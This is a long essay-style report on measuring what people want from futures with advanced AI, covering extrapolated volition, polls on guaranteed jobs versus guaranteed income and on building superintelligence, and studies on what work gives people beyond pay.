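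### Choices that change the chooser

Ruth may be unable to imagine the life she is refusing. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences teach people things they could not have learned any other way, and also change what they want. Her main real example is having a child. She also imagines someone deciding whether to become a vampire. Every vampire they ask recommends it, but becoming a vampire may have changed what those vampires want.

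Suppose that Ruth now rates the jobs future at 8 out of 10 and the abundance future at 3. After twenty years of abundance she would rate it at 9, while after twenty years in the jobs future she would still rate it at 8. Abundance is better if we judge by how satisfied she ends up, but that standard might also favor a drug that made her content with anything. Her current preferences strongly favor the jobs future.

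The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes taking a weighted average of the ratings of a person's present and future selves. If today's Ruth has weight *w*, abundance scores 3*w* + 9(1 − *w*), while the jobs future scores 8 whatever the weight. Abundance scores higher only if *w* is less than one-sixth. The disagreement is then about the value of *w*, which the calculation does not determine.

Paul suggests that people facing such a choice should ask whether they want to discover what the new life would be like. That may be good advice for someone thinking of having a child, but it is less suitable for a majority deciding for everybody. Some critics reply that we can learn from people who have already made a similar change. Ruth can find out how retired carpenters are doing, even though she can't feel what retirement is like. This helps, although retired carpenters live in a world that still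 needs other people's work. Trials that participants can leave would help more, if they last long enough for their preferences to change.

### Wishes about how other people live

Later in the interview, Ruth adds that nobody should live without working. This is an external preference, one about how other people live or what they receive. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) that counting such preferences can undermine the equality that voting is supposed to respect. He gives the example of a town choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre. Suppose 40 people want to swim, 50 want to see plays, and 20 would use neither but think the theatre is immoral. The theatre wins by 50 to 40 if only people's wishes for their own lives count. If the disapproving votes count too, it loses by 60 to 50, and the playgoers go without a theatre because other people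 disapprove of how they live.

Dworkin knew that a ballot does not show why someone voted as they did, so he proposed giving individuals rights against the decisions in which external preferences were most likely to prevail. In a 1977 essay on morality and rational behaviour, the economist John Harsanyi excluded only clearly antisocial preferences, such as those arising from malice, envy or resentment. He thought utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards others, and that goodwill to one person does not require helping them hurt someone else.

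How to treat Ruth's remark depends on why she made it. If she resents idle people, both Dworkin and Harsanyi would leave it out. If she thinks idleness makes people miserable, she means well, but she is making a factual claim that research could test. If she thinks it unfair to live off other people's labour, she is making an argument about justice, and others should answer it as an argument. It is weaker against the abundance future, where machines do the work.

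"I want to be needed" is harder to classify. It is a wish about Ruth's own life, but it can come true only if other people lack something she can give them. The wish to marry also depends on someone else, and nobody regards it as an attempt to govern other people. The wish to be needed should count in the same way, without giving anyone a duty to satisfy it. An interviewer could ask Ruth whether she would still want her job if her customers could get equally good tables free from a machine, and bought hers only because the law made them. If she says no, she wants people to actually need her, and such a law would not make them do so. If she says yes, she may care more about the routine or the status than about being needed, or she may be willing to restrict her customers for her own sake. She might also be happy if her family and neighbours relied on her, which could still happen in the abundance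 future.

Excluding every external preference would go too far, because it would discard a parent's wish for her children to have a good life, or a Swede's concern for workers in Manila. A success criterion also concerns how everyone lives, so asking people about it invites such preferences. The best course is to ask separately what people want for themselves and for others, report both, and give no weight to a wish to restrict people that rests only on disapproval of them.

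### Extrapolated volition

Some theorists would give the final word to idealised preferences. Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, wrote his essay to explain what a superintelligence should aim for. His answer was humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they were wiser and had grown up further together. The AI would build a model of each person's mind and alter it. In Ruth's case, the process would go something like this:

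1. The AI corrects the model's factual beliefs. If Ruth wrongly expects people without jobs to fall apart, her model learns otherwise.
2. It gives the model more time and ability to think, so that she might find a better way to get what she is after.
3. It takes account of the person she wishes she were. If her refusal is partly envy of an idle brother-in-law, and she dislikes her own envy, the envy loses its influence.
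4. It models her developing alongside other people, because values change through argument and company.
5. It looks for agreement across humanity. Strength and clarity matter as well as numbers, so a firm wish of 10% of people might offset a weak, confused one of 60%.
6. It asks whether the improved people would approve of this whole procedure, and replaces the procedure if they would not.

The AI would also track how far to trust the results. Yudkowsky calls their unpredictability "spread", their self-contradiction "muddle", and the difficulty of explaining them to the present Ruth "distance". More of any of these should make the AI more reluctant to act, especially when bringing something about rather than preventing it. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should stop safely. In an update within the essay, Yudkowsky demotes the detailed rules about agreement to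 suggestions because he came to fear that they would make a bad starting procedure too hard to replace.

One objection is that idealisation has no unique result. The philosopher David Sobel argued in 1994 that a fully informed person would have to know what very different lives are like from the inside, and that some of these experiences exclude each other. Someone who remembers great luxury cannot know how village life feels to a person who has never heard of anything else. If Ruth's model experiences the lives in sequence, the order may affect her verdict. Erasing her memory between lives and restoring it at the end would not settle which standpoint she should compare them from.

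The choice of procedure raises a similar problem. If the present Ruth chooses how to idealise herself, her present mistakes may influence the choice. If the idealised Ruth chooses, someone must already have decided how to idealise her. Her approval afterwards proves little, because successful brainwashing would also produce approval. A defender can reply that most reasonable procedures might produce many of the same results, and that Yudkowsky's AI would leave options open where the results differed. The procedures might well all rule out mass torture, but they are much less likely to all favour the same one of the four futures.

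Even if there were a single right answer, nobody could check that the AI had found it. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", who could approve or veto the predicted outcome but not change it. But he points out that many Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, sometimes because of its moral progress. A judge horrified by the outcome may have found a terrible mistake or may just have outdated values. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* adds the objection that liberals deny any agent the authority to determine other people's values for them, even if the extrapolation recommended a liberal society.

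Yudkowsky sets a much stricter limit on how far human beings may extrapolate someone's wishes than on how far his imagined AI may. He says a helpful person should not go beyond the point where a friend would readily agree, and if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Anyone running an elicitation should follow the same rule. They can tell Ruth what she may have overlooked, but if she still refuses the abundance future, they should record her refusal.

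### Whether preferences are the right target

Some researchers think preferences are the wrong target, however well they are collected. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and colleagues (2024) criticise the common assumption that an AI system is aligned if it satisfies human preferences. They argue that preference rankings leave out much of what people mean by values such as dignity or friendship, and that people cannot always rank the things they value. They propose aligning each system with standards that suit its social role, such as assistant, and that are negotiated by the people it affects.

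Ruth may have no ranking of the jobs future and the abundance future. Suppose she thinks neither is better. If she were exactly indifferent, an extra £1,000 a year in the abundance future should make her prefer it. If it doesn't, she isn't indifferent but unable to compare usefulness with wealth. An interviewer who makes her choose will record a preference she doesn't have.

A defender of preferences can answer that a ranking may cover whole ways of life, including friendship and dignity, and that it may have gaps. Negotiation also depends on preferences, because people negotiate with them in mind and will reject standards they strongly dislike. Role-based standards are better suited to deciding how an assistant should behave than to choosing among the four futures, since that choice determines which roles will exist. The criticism is more persuasive about what to record. Ruth should be able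 to answer "I can't compare them", and the record should include her reason, because someone who can't compare the futures might still say clearly what she is afraid of losing.

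## What people say about futures with advanced AI

Pollsters have asked the public many versions of Ruth's question. Most respondents prefer a future with jobs to one with a guaranteed income, and most do not want anyone to build superintelligence until it is safe. But the size of both majorities depends on the wording and, above all, on the other options offered.

### A life without compulsory work

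The closest thing to a poll on a future of abundance is in the blog post *My hobby*, by the pseudonymous nablatheta, who paid a polling company to ask Americans odd questions. One question was whether the world would be better or worse if everyone could work on whatever they liked, for as long as they liked, and still live well, while robots did whatever nobody wanted to do. The blogger expected more than 80% to be in favour, but 51% were. Suspecting that the robots had made people think of lost jobs, the blogger tried a second version in which goods appeared by magic and were taken from nobody, but support fell. A third version dropped the magic and the free time, and offered everyone ten times their present income after inflation.

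| What everyone would get | In favour | Against | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice of work and a good life, with robots doing the rest | 51% | 25% | 24% |
| Much the same, with the goods appearing by magic | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Ten times their present income | 39% | 19% | 42% |

A few hundred people answered each question, so each figure has a margin of error of roughly four to seven points. The fall from 51% to 38% is probably real, but the difference between 38% and 39% is well within the margin of error. No single objection easily explains the results. If people mainly disliked the thought of robots taking jobs, the magic version should have been more popular. If they mainly wanted to be needed, they should have welcomed the tenfold income, which lets everyone keep their job. Some people may have refused to take magic seriously, or suspected a catch. Others may have thought that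 prices would rise along with incomes, whatever the question said. Each version changed several things at once, so nobody can tell which change affected the answers.

Nobody can check the sample either. The polling company's terms forbid customers from publishing results under its name, and nablatheta admits that readers have to take the numbers on trust.

People liked another proposal in the same series much more. When asked whether they would choose to live forever in perfect health and youth, with the right to change their minds, 66% said yes and 14% said no. This question was about the respondent's own life, while the questions about work concerned the whole world, and people may happily accept something for themselves that they would hesitate to give to everybody.

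### How much of a good thing

People may also want less than the maximum. In *How much is enough in a perfect world?* (2018), Hornsey, Bain and colleagues asked 2,392 people in nine countries and regions, and then more than 5,600 people in 27, to choose their ideal level of various good things. The happiness scale ran from 0 ("only sadness") to 100 ("only happiness, no sadness ever"). On average, people's ideals for their own happiness, pleasure, freedom, health and self-esteem fell between about 70 and 80. In the first study, more than a third wanted perfect health, but fewer than one in ten wanted perfect happiness.

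People set limits on their lifespans too. In the first study, the median ideal was 90 years if they aged normally and 120 if a pill kept them young, and only 29% of people offered the pill wrote "forever". In the second study, the median for Americans offered the pill was 250 years, so fewer than half of them wrote "forever". These results are hard to reconcile with the blog's 66% unless the question format affects the answers. People are more likely to accept a yes-or-no offer with a way out than to write "forever" in a blank space for a number, which makes them think about how many years would be enough.

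Hornsey and colleagues expected more moderate ideals in what they call holistic cultures, those shaped mainly by traditions such as Buddhism, Confucianism and Hinduism. In the second study, people in these cultures averaged 72 on the five scales for their own lives, compared with 78 elsewhere. Their median ideal lifespan with the pill was 100 years, compared with 150 elsewhere. A habit of avoiding the ends of a scale could explain some of the gap. But people wrote in their ideal lifespans without a scale, and Indonesia and the Philippines, which are Asian but not holistic by this definition, had some of the highest ideals.

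The evidence for a cultural difference is fairly good. The evidence that people want only three-quarters of a good thing is weaker, because the top of each scale was so extreme. A person might reject a life without any sadness, because they could not grieve for a parent, and still want to be much happier than they are. The two groups also had about the same ideals for society as a whole, which is what a success criterion concerns.

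### Jobs or a guaranteed income

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* describes the best international evidence on the choice between the jobs future and something like the abundance future. The project, which consults the public about AI, worked with the Windfall Trust in 2026 to survey 1,041 people in 64 countries for the eighth round of its Global Dialogues. Respondents compared two societies in which AI handled most tasks: a "Guaranteed Jobs Society", where people worked shorter hours in better conditions, and a "Guaranteed Income Society", where work was no longer central. 52% chose the jobs society and 39% the income society.

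People preferred jobs by a clear margin in Africa, Asia, Europe and South America, and by a narrower 47% to 41% in North America. People in financial difficulty also preferred jobs, except those who disliked the job they had, who split about evenly.

Participants gave their reasons in their own words and voted on one another's. Among those who chose jobs, 60% agreed that work is part of one's purpose in life, and 59% agreed that a society without jobs risks crime and drug problems. Among those who chose income, 62% agreed that people can do meaningful things without having to work to survive. Few people on either side defended work because of the pay. Agreement was highest among the undecided, 72% of whom agreed that income brings freedom, that work often brings purpose and company, and that balancing the two is difficult.

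People in different cultures disagreed more about the reasons than about the choice. Only 10% of Buddhist participants agreed that a guaranteed income would breed "laziness, corruption, and decadence", compared with 75% of participants in Indonesia. Only 19% of Buddhists agreed that many people would just drink, take drugs, eat and sleep, compared with 79% of people aged 56 to 65. The true gaps are probably smaller, because the project averaged only 16 people per country, which left some groups tiny, and it picked out the statements and groups that differed most. Still, a success criterion based on the idea that idleness corrupts people would offend many of the people it was meant to serve. These statements are also largely about how other people would behave, like Ruth's remark that nobody should live without working.

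After defining a good job in their own terms, only 26.6% of participants said they had one, but 66.8% said their job made a meaningful contribution to the world. At least 40% therefore had a job they considered meaningful but not good. The Collective Intelligence Project concludes that people are defending what jobs provide at their best. This conclusion fits the question, in which the jobs came with better conditions than most workers have now. A government that guaranteed everyone a job much like today's would not give these people what they chose.

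The project recruited people online through Prolific, a company that supplies paid research participants. Two-thirds of those recruited were under 35, and 98% encountered AI at least weekly. The project warns that the result is a structured dialogue, not a representative poll.

Americans in larger samples lean the same way. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, asked 12,000 of them to imagine that robots and AI did almost all paid work. Ramamurti reports in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* that they preferred a government jobs guarantee to a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, working or not). Younger people and non-voters were the keenest on being free to pursue their interests, but fewer than 30% of even those groups saw that freedom as a good thing. Blue Rose's respondents were probably weighing it against the dignity and purpose that jobs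 provide, which may be why it was so much less popular than in the blogger's poll.

The most common view about ownership was that every citizen should have an equal share of the robots and AI systems. This relates to the fear of depending on the government's goodwill, since owning part of the machines gives a person a claim to the income.

### What the alternative does to the answer

Measured support for a guaranteed income depends on what other options people are given. In May 2017, the Pew Research Center asked 4,135 American adults about two policies for a world in which machines could do many human jobs. When asked about each separately, 60% favoured a guaranteed income to meet basic needs, and 58% favoured paying people for tasks that machines could do faster and more cheaply, so at least 18% favoured both. In 2026, according to The Western Journal, a conservative news site, 62% of voters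 in a Heartland/Rasmussen survey supported taxing technology companies to give every American a basic income. The site opposes the policy, so it had little reason to exaggerate public support.

In March 2026, Blue Rose Research asked people to choose one priority for protecting Americans from job losses. Its report, *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), reports that 54% chose creating good-paying jobs, 17% chose direct income support, and 15% wanted the government to stay out of it.

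| Poll | How people answered | For income | For jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Each policy separately | 60% | 58% |
| Heartland/Rasmussen | Income only, with a tax to pay for it | 62% | Not offered |
| Collective Intelligence Project | One of two societies | 39% | 52% |
| Blue Rose Research | One priority for government | 17% | 54% |

The samples and dates differ, so the wording does not explain the whole range. But the pattern fits the idea that many people find a guaranteed income acceptable and a good job better. Most of these polls also described an income that would cover basic needs, or left its size open, whereas the abundance future involves a much higher income. Jerusalem Demsas, the editor of The Argument, said of her magazine's own poll that a voter's view of basic income may depend on whether they imagine $15,000 or $50,000.

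In the Global Dialogues, the preference between public services and cash reversed even more sharply from one question to another. When asked what they would want for their community if AI automated many jobs, 57% of respondents chose free public services such as healthcare and housing, and cash came last with 10%. When asked how a global AI fund should deliver its resources, 67% chose cash sent directly to people, and only 9% chose government grants or better public services. If the same people answered both questions, at least 24% of them chose services for their community but cash from the fund.

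The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but do not trust public institutions to provide them. In the same survey, 56% distrusted their government to do what is right, and nearly half named corruption as a concern about any such fund. This explanation is plausible, and it would mean that people were not contradicting themselves, because the first question is about what a community should have and the second is about whom to trust with the money. Asking only one of them would have given a misleading result, a large majority either for services or for cash.

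Small changes in wording can matter too. When Blue Rose asked people about AI's "future development", optimists led pessimists by 44% to 41%. When it asked about AI's "long-term impact" on "society as a whole", pessimists led by 39% to 18%, and 29% were not sure. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, accuses the firm in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) of burying the first result and featuring a more alarming one, that 69% expect AI more intelligent than humans to be mostly harmful. The complaint about prominence is fair, but ITIF presents the 44% to 41% result as the public's actual sentiment, when the same document contains a much more pessimistic answer to nearly the same question.

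### Hopes and fears

The largest of these surveys is the first Anthropic Public Record, for which the polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Anthropic has also interviewed 81,000 of its own users, but this was its first survey of the general public, including people who do not use AI. Anthropic (2026) reports that 48% put curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes for AI, compared with 36% for helping people with disabilities. The most common fears were job loss (64%), people becoming unable to think for themselves (56%) and misinformation (52%).

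The survey doesn't show that more people fear job loss than hope for cures, because respondents could pick only three of 17 hopes but as many of the 20 fears as they liked. Anthropic warns against comparing the two sets of figures. The huge sample keeps the sampling error to 0.6 points, but it doesn't correct for the difference in format.

Job loss was the leading fear in every state and among supporters of both parties. It was less common among people who used AI at work every day (54%) than among people who did not use it at all (70%). Using AI may reassure people, or less worried people may be more willing to use it. Either way, a company that consulted only its users would underestimate how common the fear is.

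The survey covered AI's effects one at a time, so it does not measure how many people would accept the abundance future. It does show that Americans most want cures from AI. In the limited-AI future, where the most capable systems are never built, people would go without any cures that only those systems could find.

### Whether to build superintelligence

Other pollsters have asked whether anyone should build such systems. When nablatheta asked if superintelligent AI was a good idea, 6% said yes and 75% said it was a bad one. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults, who first read a description of "superhuman AI", which would far exceed the best human performance at almost every mental task. Of these, 30% said that nobody should ever develop it, 34% would allow it only after developers had confirmed that it was safe and controllable,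 and 16% wanted development to go ahead through normal business or as fast as possible.

In the same survey, 66% thought creating abundance and ending scarcity was a good reason to build superhuman AI, and 66% thought the possible extinction of humanity was a good reason not to, so at least 32% accepted both reasons. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause, though it would be hard to have both. The Future of Life Institute, which sponsored the survey, titled its summary *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). That title is fair as long as readers notice that fewer than a third chose outright prohibition.

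*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an AI Policy Institute survey of 1,007 likely voters conducted in June 2026, provides the clearest test of how wording affects answers. It asked about a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proved them safe. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. The institute concludes that people were rejecting an unregulated industry more than they were calling for prohibition. A parallel question about local data centres supports this interpretation. Support for banning them was 57% when the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules, and 38% when the alternative came with safeguards.

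Responses to newer polls depend just as much on what the question proposes. In September 2026, Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, and Common Dreams reports that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. The bill combines a temporary pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence, so someone who wanted only the pause might still have said yes. It also describes the banned systems as able to resist attempts to shut them down, which few people would want. Later that month, Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about companies building AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% were opposed. Some of them may object less to such AI being built than to companies building it.

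| What people considered | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Whether superintelligent AI is a good idea | 6% good, 75% bad | nablatheta |
| When to develop superhuman AI | 30% never, 34% once safe, 16% sooner | Bryson Gillette |
| Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation | AI Policy Institute |
| Temporary ban or mandatory standards | 21% ban, 66% standards | AI Policy Institute |
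| A pause and a permanent ban together | 68% support, 25% oppose | Common Dreams |
| Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% oppose | Mousicos |

People give milder answers to questions about speed. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll in which 64% chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, which covers a September poll, is that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

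Together, the polls suggest that most Americans would reject the limited-AI future as a permanent arrangement but would accept it until someone showed that more capable systems were safe. This condition concerns how the transition happens and leaves open what people want afterwards. Someone who insists on proof of safety could then welcome the abundance future, or could still want to be needed.

### Separating the objections

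Researchers can use a factorial survey to find out which features of a future people object to. They write a description with parts that vary and show each version to a different random group. Because the groups are random, a large difference in their answers can be attributed to the parts that changed.

Suppose that Ruth and 1,999 others each read one of four descriptions of a world in which machines do most of the work and everyone receives twice today's average income. In two of the descriptions, the constitution guarantees the income, and in the other two, parliament decides each year whether to continue it. Within each pair, one description says that most adults do something every week that other people depend on, and the other says that nobody needs anyone else's work. Each person then says whether they would accept the future they read about. The approval rates here are invented.

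| | People needed | People not needed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income secure | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Income insecure | 40% | 25% | 32.5% |
| Average | 55% | 37.5% | |

Being needed raises average approval by 17.5 points, from 37.5% to 55%, and a secure income raises it by 27.5 points, from 32.5% to 60%. If a government could provide only one of the two, more people would accept security, since 50% accept a secure life in which nobody needs them and only 40% accept being needed without a secure income. But guaranteeing an income would not satisfy everyone, because even with a secure income, approval is 20 points lower when people are not needed.

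The effect of one feature might also depend on the other. In the table, being needed adds 20 points when the income is secure and 15 when it is not. With 500 people in each group, the margin of error is about four points for each main effect but about eight for this five-point difference, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Reducing the eight-point margin to five would take about 5,500 people in total.

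The same method can cover the other two objections to abundance, loss of control over one's own life and loss of the power to resist. Half the versions could say that people may overrule any AI decision about their own lives and, independently, half could say that citizens can still remove the government. Four features with two settings each make 16 versions, but the sample does not have to be four times larger, because every answer helps to measure all four effects.

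Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) used this kind of design in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025, they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and asked them to pick one from each pair. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Putting safety first raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points, from roughly 44% to 56%, which was about four times the effect of either other feature. The preference for safety appeared in all seven countries, though in China it was too small to rule out chance.

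Even with random assignment, some people in the "secure" groups may doubt that any constitution can protect an income for long, especially when nobody needs their work and they have nothing to bargain with. Part of the 17.5 points would then reflect fear of losing the income, and the survey would overstate how much people value being needed for its own sake. The researcher should ask people afterwards how secure they thought the income was.

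The averages also don't show how many people care about being needed. A gap of 17.5 points could mean that 17.5% of people would change from no to yes if they were needed and nobody would change the other way. It could also mean that 30% would change to yes and 12.5%, who would rather be left alone, would change to no. Showing each person several versions would show who switches, though people who notice the pattern may answer to look consistent.

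### Answers without a price

None of these polls asked people how much they would give up. A factorial survey can estimate this by also varying income, though respondents would only be imagining the loss. If cutting everyone's income by 10% lowered approval by five points, and each further cut had the same effect, being needed would be worth about 35% of income.

People can also express strong opinions in a survey about issues that concern them little. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, of whom 27% said that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Voters who called extinction likely but didn't prioritize AI may feel helpless, or they may have ticked "likely" without meaning much by it. Such answers are a poor guide to how hard people would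 fight for or against a future.

Many respondents do not accept the premise of questions about advanced AI. In mid-2025, only 25% of the Americans polled by the blogger nablatheta thought superhuman AI would ever be possible, and only 35% did when the question was asked again months later. Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce* (2026) collected nearly 1,000 written answers about how people should earn a living and find a purpose if AI keeps doing more of the work. The most common theme was work that needs a human presence, such as nursing and teaching, and many others recommended skilled trades. "AI will never turn a wrench," wrote one woman. An electrician expected his own job to last another 10 to 20 years. Most of these people explained how they would stay needed but did not say how they would feel if they couldn't.

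Anyone who runs such a survey should therefore ask people what they expect to happen as well as what they want, and report the answers of those who accept the premise separately. A few of the beliefs behind the answers can also be checked. For example, many of the people who chose jobs in the Global Dialogues did so partly because they expected a society without work to suffer from crime, drugs and boredom. Researchers could check that expectation by studying the many people who already live without a job.

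## Testing the fear of not being needed against evidence on work

Many of the people who chose a jobs society expected life without work to lack purpose. Research on people who have lost a job, left one or never needed one can partly test that expectation.

### What a job gives besides pay

The classic study is of Marienthal, an Austrian village that lived off a single textile factory until the factory closed early in the Great Depression. The social psychologist Marie Jahoda published it with Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel in 1933. The unemployed villagers had far more free time than before but did less with it. They borrowed about half as many library books as two years earlier, even though the library had stopped charging for loans. Men who filled in time sheets could account for only a few events in a whole day. Running a household still filled the women's hours, but one of them longed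 to go back to the factory, and "not only for the money".

Jahoda later argued that a job has five benefits besides pay. It structures the day, puts people in contact with others outside the family, involves them in a shared purpose, gives them a recognised place in society, and keeps them active. She called these benefits latent because nobody sets up a factory to provide them.

Only the shared purpose and the recognised place have much to do with being needed. A choir that rehearses on Tuesdays gives its members a timetable, company and something to do, even if nobody depends on its singing. The abundance future could therefore replace much of what Ruth gets from carpentry without giving her what she asked for.

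The psychologist David Fryer thought Jahoda had underrated the loss of control. In his view, much of the harm from unemployment comes from being too poor and insecure to plan one's own life. A secure high income would prevent much of the harm if Fryer is right, but not if Jahoda is. The Marienthal study can't show which of them is right, because the villagers lost their work and most of their income at the same time.

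### Paid work compared with equal cash

Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, separated the effects of work and pay in an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, where the law bars refugees from formal jobs. They randomly assigned camp blocks to one of three groups for eight weeks. People in the work group walked around their block four times a day, three days a week on average, and recorded on picture sheets what 15 of their neighbours were doing. This took about two and a half hours a day and paid 450 taka (about $5.30) a week. The cash group received the same amount for answering a five-minute weekly survey, and the control group received 50 taka for the survey.

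The researchers combined depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth, sociability, sense of control and sense of stability into one index of standardised scores. Compared with the control group, work raised the index by 0.21 and cash raised it by 0.06, though the effect of cash could have been chance. Work also reduced depression severity by 0.24 standard deviations (a measure of how much people typically differ), while a year of weekly counselling for mothers in the same camps had reduced it by 0.15. Life satisfaction, unlike the other measures, rose in both the work and cash groups.

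At the end, the researchers offered the workers a surprise extra week. About 70% were willing to do it for nothing. Roughly 55% still preferred unpaid work when the alternative was 200 taka for a short survey, and 200 taka was about what the average participant had in savings. (The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 66%.)

Hussam and colleagues found little sign that the gain came from timetables or company, both of which are on Jahoda's list. Giving some workers a calendar with their working days marked made no difference. Workers had slightly more conversations than the cash group, but the extra conversations happened on their days off. People who had been the most idle beforehand gained no more than the rest. The clearest change was in how much people thought they were worth to their families. Men ranked themselves higher within the family if they had worked, and apparently lower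 if they had only received cash. Women ranked themselves higher in both cases.

This is strong evidence that work can matter apart from its pay, at least to people in desperate circumstances. More than three-quarters of the sample qualified as depressed at the start, and they had few other ways to be useful. A clerical job with a kind employer may mean much more in a refugee camp than in a rich town with many clubs and colleges. The men's results also complicate both sides of the argument about abundance, because they suggest that a man may feel diminished by money he has not worked for, but also that he cares more about his value to the people at home than about whether the wider economy needs him.

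### Marienthal, ninety years later

In October 2020, the public employment service of Lower Austria started a job guarantee in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that now includes Marienthal. It guaranteed a job to every resident who had been out of work for at least nine months. Kasy and Lehner helped design the programme and evaluated it in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2025). They matched the first 62 participants into similar pairs and randomly chose which member of each pair would start four months before the other. After about eight weeks of training, some people took subsidised jobs with ordinary employers. Most joined a new social enterprise, where they restored furniture, looked after public gardens, helped elderly residents and refurbished the local museum. Accepting a job was voluntary, and everyone who was offered one after the training took it.

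In February 2021, when only the first group was working, the researchers surveyed both groups on Jahoda's five benefits and on financial strain. The last column of the table shows how often chance alone would produce a gain at least as large as the one observed.

| Benefit | Gain from the job, on a 100-point scale | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Less financial strain | 20 | 0.3% |
| Social recognition | 14 | 3% |
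| Activity | 11 | 6% |
| Social contact | 9 | 12% |
| Shared purpose | 6 | 16% |
| Time structure | 5 | 17% |

The average gain was 11 points, and nearly a third of it came from reduced financial strain. Participants' income rose from €888 to €1,280 a month, so the trial, unlike the camp experiment, cannot separate Jahoda's explanation from Fryer's. Symptoms of anxiety and depression did not clearly improve. Only 43 people answered these questions, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

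Kasy and Lehner found much the same gains when they compared participants with unemployed people in similar towns, and the gains had largely persisted in later surveys. Recognition rose a lot even though the jobs existed only because the state paid for them. An elderly person who wants help with the shopping needs that help even if no employer would find it profitable to provide, which answers an objection Ruth might raise, that work created for the worker's sake isn't really needed.

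### How much work is enough

In the jobs future, people would work shorter hours, and they may not need much work, if they need it at all. *A shorter working week for everyone* (Kamerāde, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used a British survey that had followed tens of thousands of working-age people since 2009. It compared each person with themselves at other times, which removes the influence of fixed traits such as temperament.

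On a 36-point scale of mental health, unemployed men who took a job of one to eight hours a week gained 1.11 points, compared with 1.78 for a standard week of 36 to 40 hours. Unemployed women gained 0.93 and 1.16 points for the same hours. One day of work a week therefore gave men about 60% of the benefit of a full-time job, and women about 80%. The men's true gain from such short hours could be from 0.2 to 2 points, because so few men work them.

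The pattern does not hold for everybody. Men who had not been looking for work, for example because of illness, showed no clear gain in mental health until they worked more than 32 hours. Women's life satisfaction hardly changed with their hours. People were also not randomly assigned their hours, so someone who finds a pleasant one-day job may differ in other ways that year.

Still, the result makes more sense if much of the benefit comes from being able to say that one has a job. It would be surprising if a job helped mainly by filling and organising time, because a person who works only on Mondays has six other days to fill. Kamerāde and colleagues conclude that societies short of work should share it out by shortening the working week, perhaps to the 15 hours that John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930. Even if AI took over four-fifths of the hours people now work, the remaining hours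 could give everyone about a day of work a week, provided that people could learn one another's jobs.

Full-time workers also seem to do well with less work. Wen Fan, a sociologist at Boston College, led the largest trial of a four-day week at full pay, which covered 2,896 employees at 141 companies in six countries. After six months, average burnout had fallen from 2.83 to 2.38 on a five-point scale, and job satisfaction had risen from 7.07 to 7.59 out of 10, according to The Jerusalem Post. Employees cut their week by about five hours on average, and Gizmodo reports that the improvements were greatest among those who cut at least eight.

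Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier* also reports that well-being was still high after twelve months and that more than 90% of the companies kept the arrangement. But the companies had volunteered, and employees who wanted to keep their day off had a reason to report high well-being. The comparison group, about 290 employees at 12 other companies, was not chosen at random. *Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours*, a 2026 review of schemes that cut hours but not pay, found that mental health improved in nine of the 11 studies that measured it. Everyone in these trials still had a job that somebody wanted done, so the results support a shorter working week but don't show how people would fare if their work were no longer needed.

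### People who do well without a job

Lottery winners offer a test of whether people suffer when they no longer have to work. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) compared Swedes who had won large prizes with similar players who had not. The winners were more satisfied with their lives for over a decade, and the effect showed no sign of fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were much smaller. According to the Swedish Institute for Social Research (SOFI), the mental health questions covered not only anxiety and sleep but also whether people felt important and able to solve everyday problems, so sudden wealth evidently did not make the winners feel useless.

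However, few of the lottery winners had tried living without work. An earlier study by Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017) found that Swedish winners cut their earnings only modestly. The lottery research is good evidence that unearned money does people no harm, but we can learn little from it about what happens to people when nobody wants their labour.

Retired people are a better test because they have stopped working. The economist Stevenson, in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, cites research by Yemiscigil, Powdthavee and Whillans (2021) in which lower-income workers felt more purpose after they retired. People who disliked their jobs may find more meaning in grandchildren or gardening.

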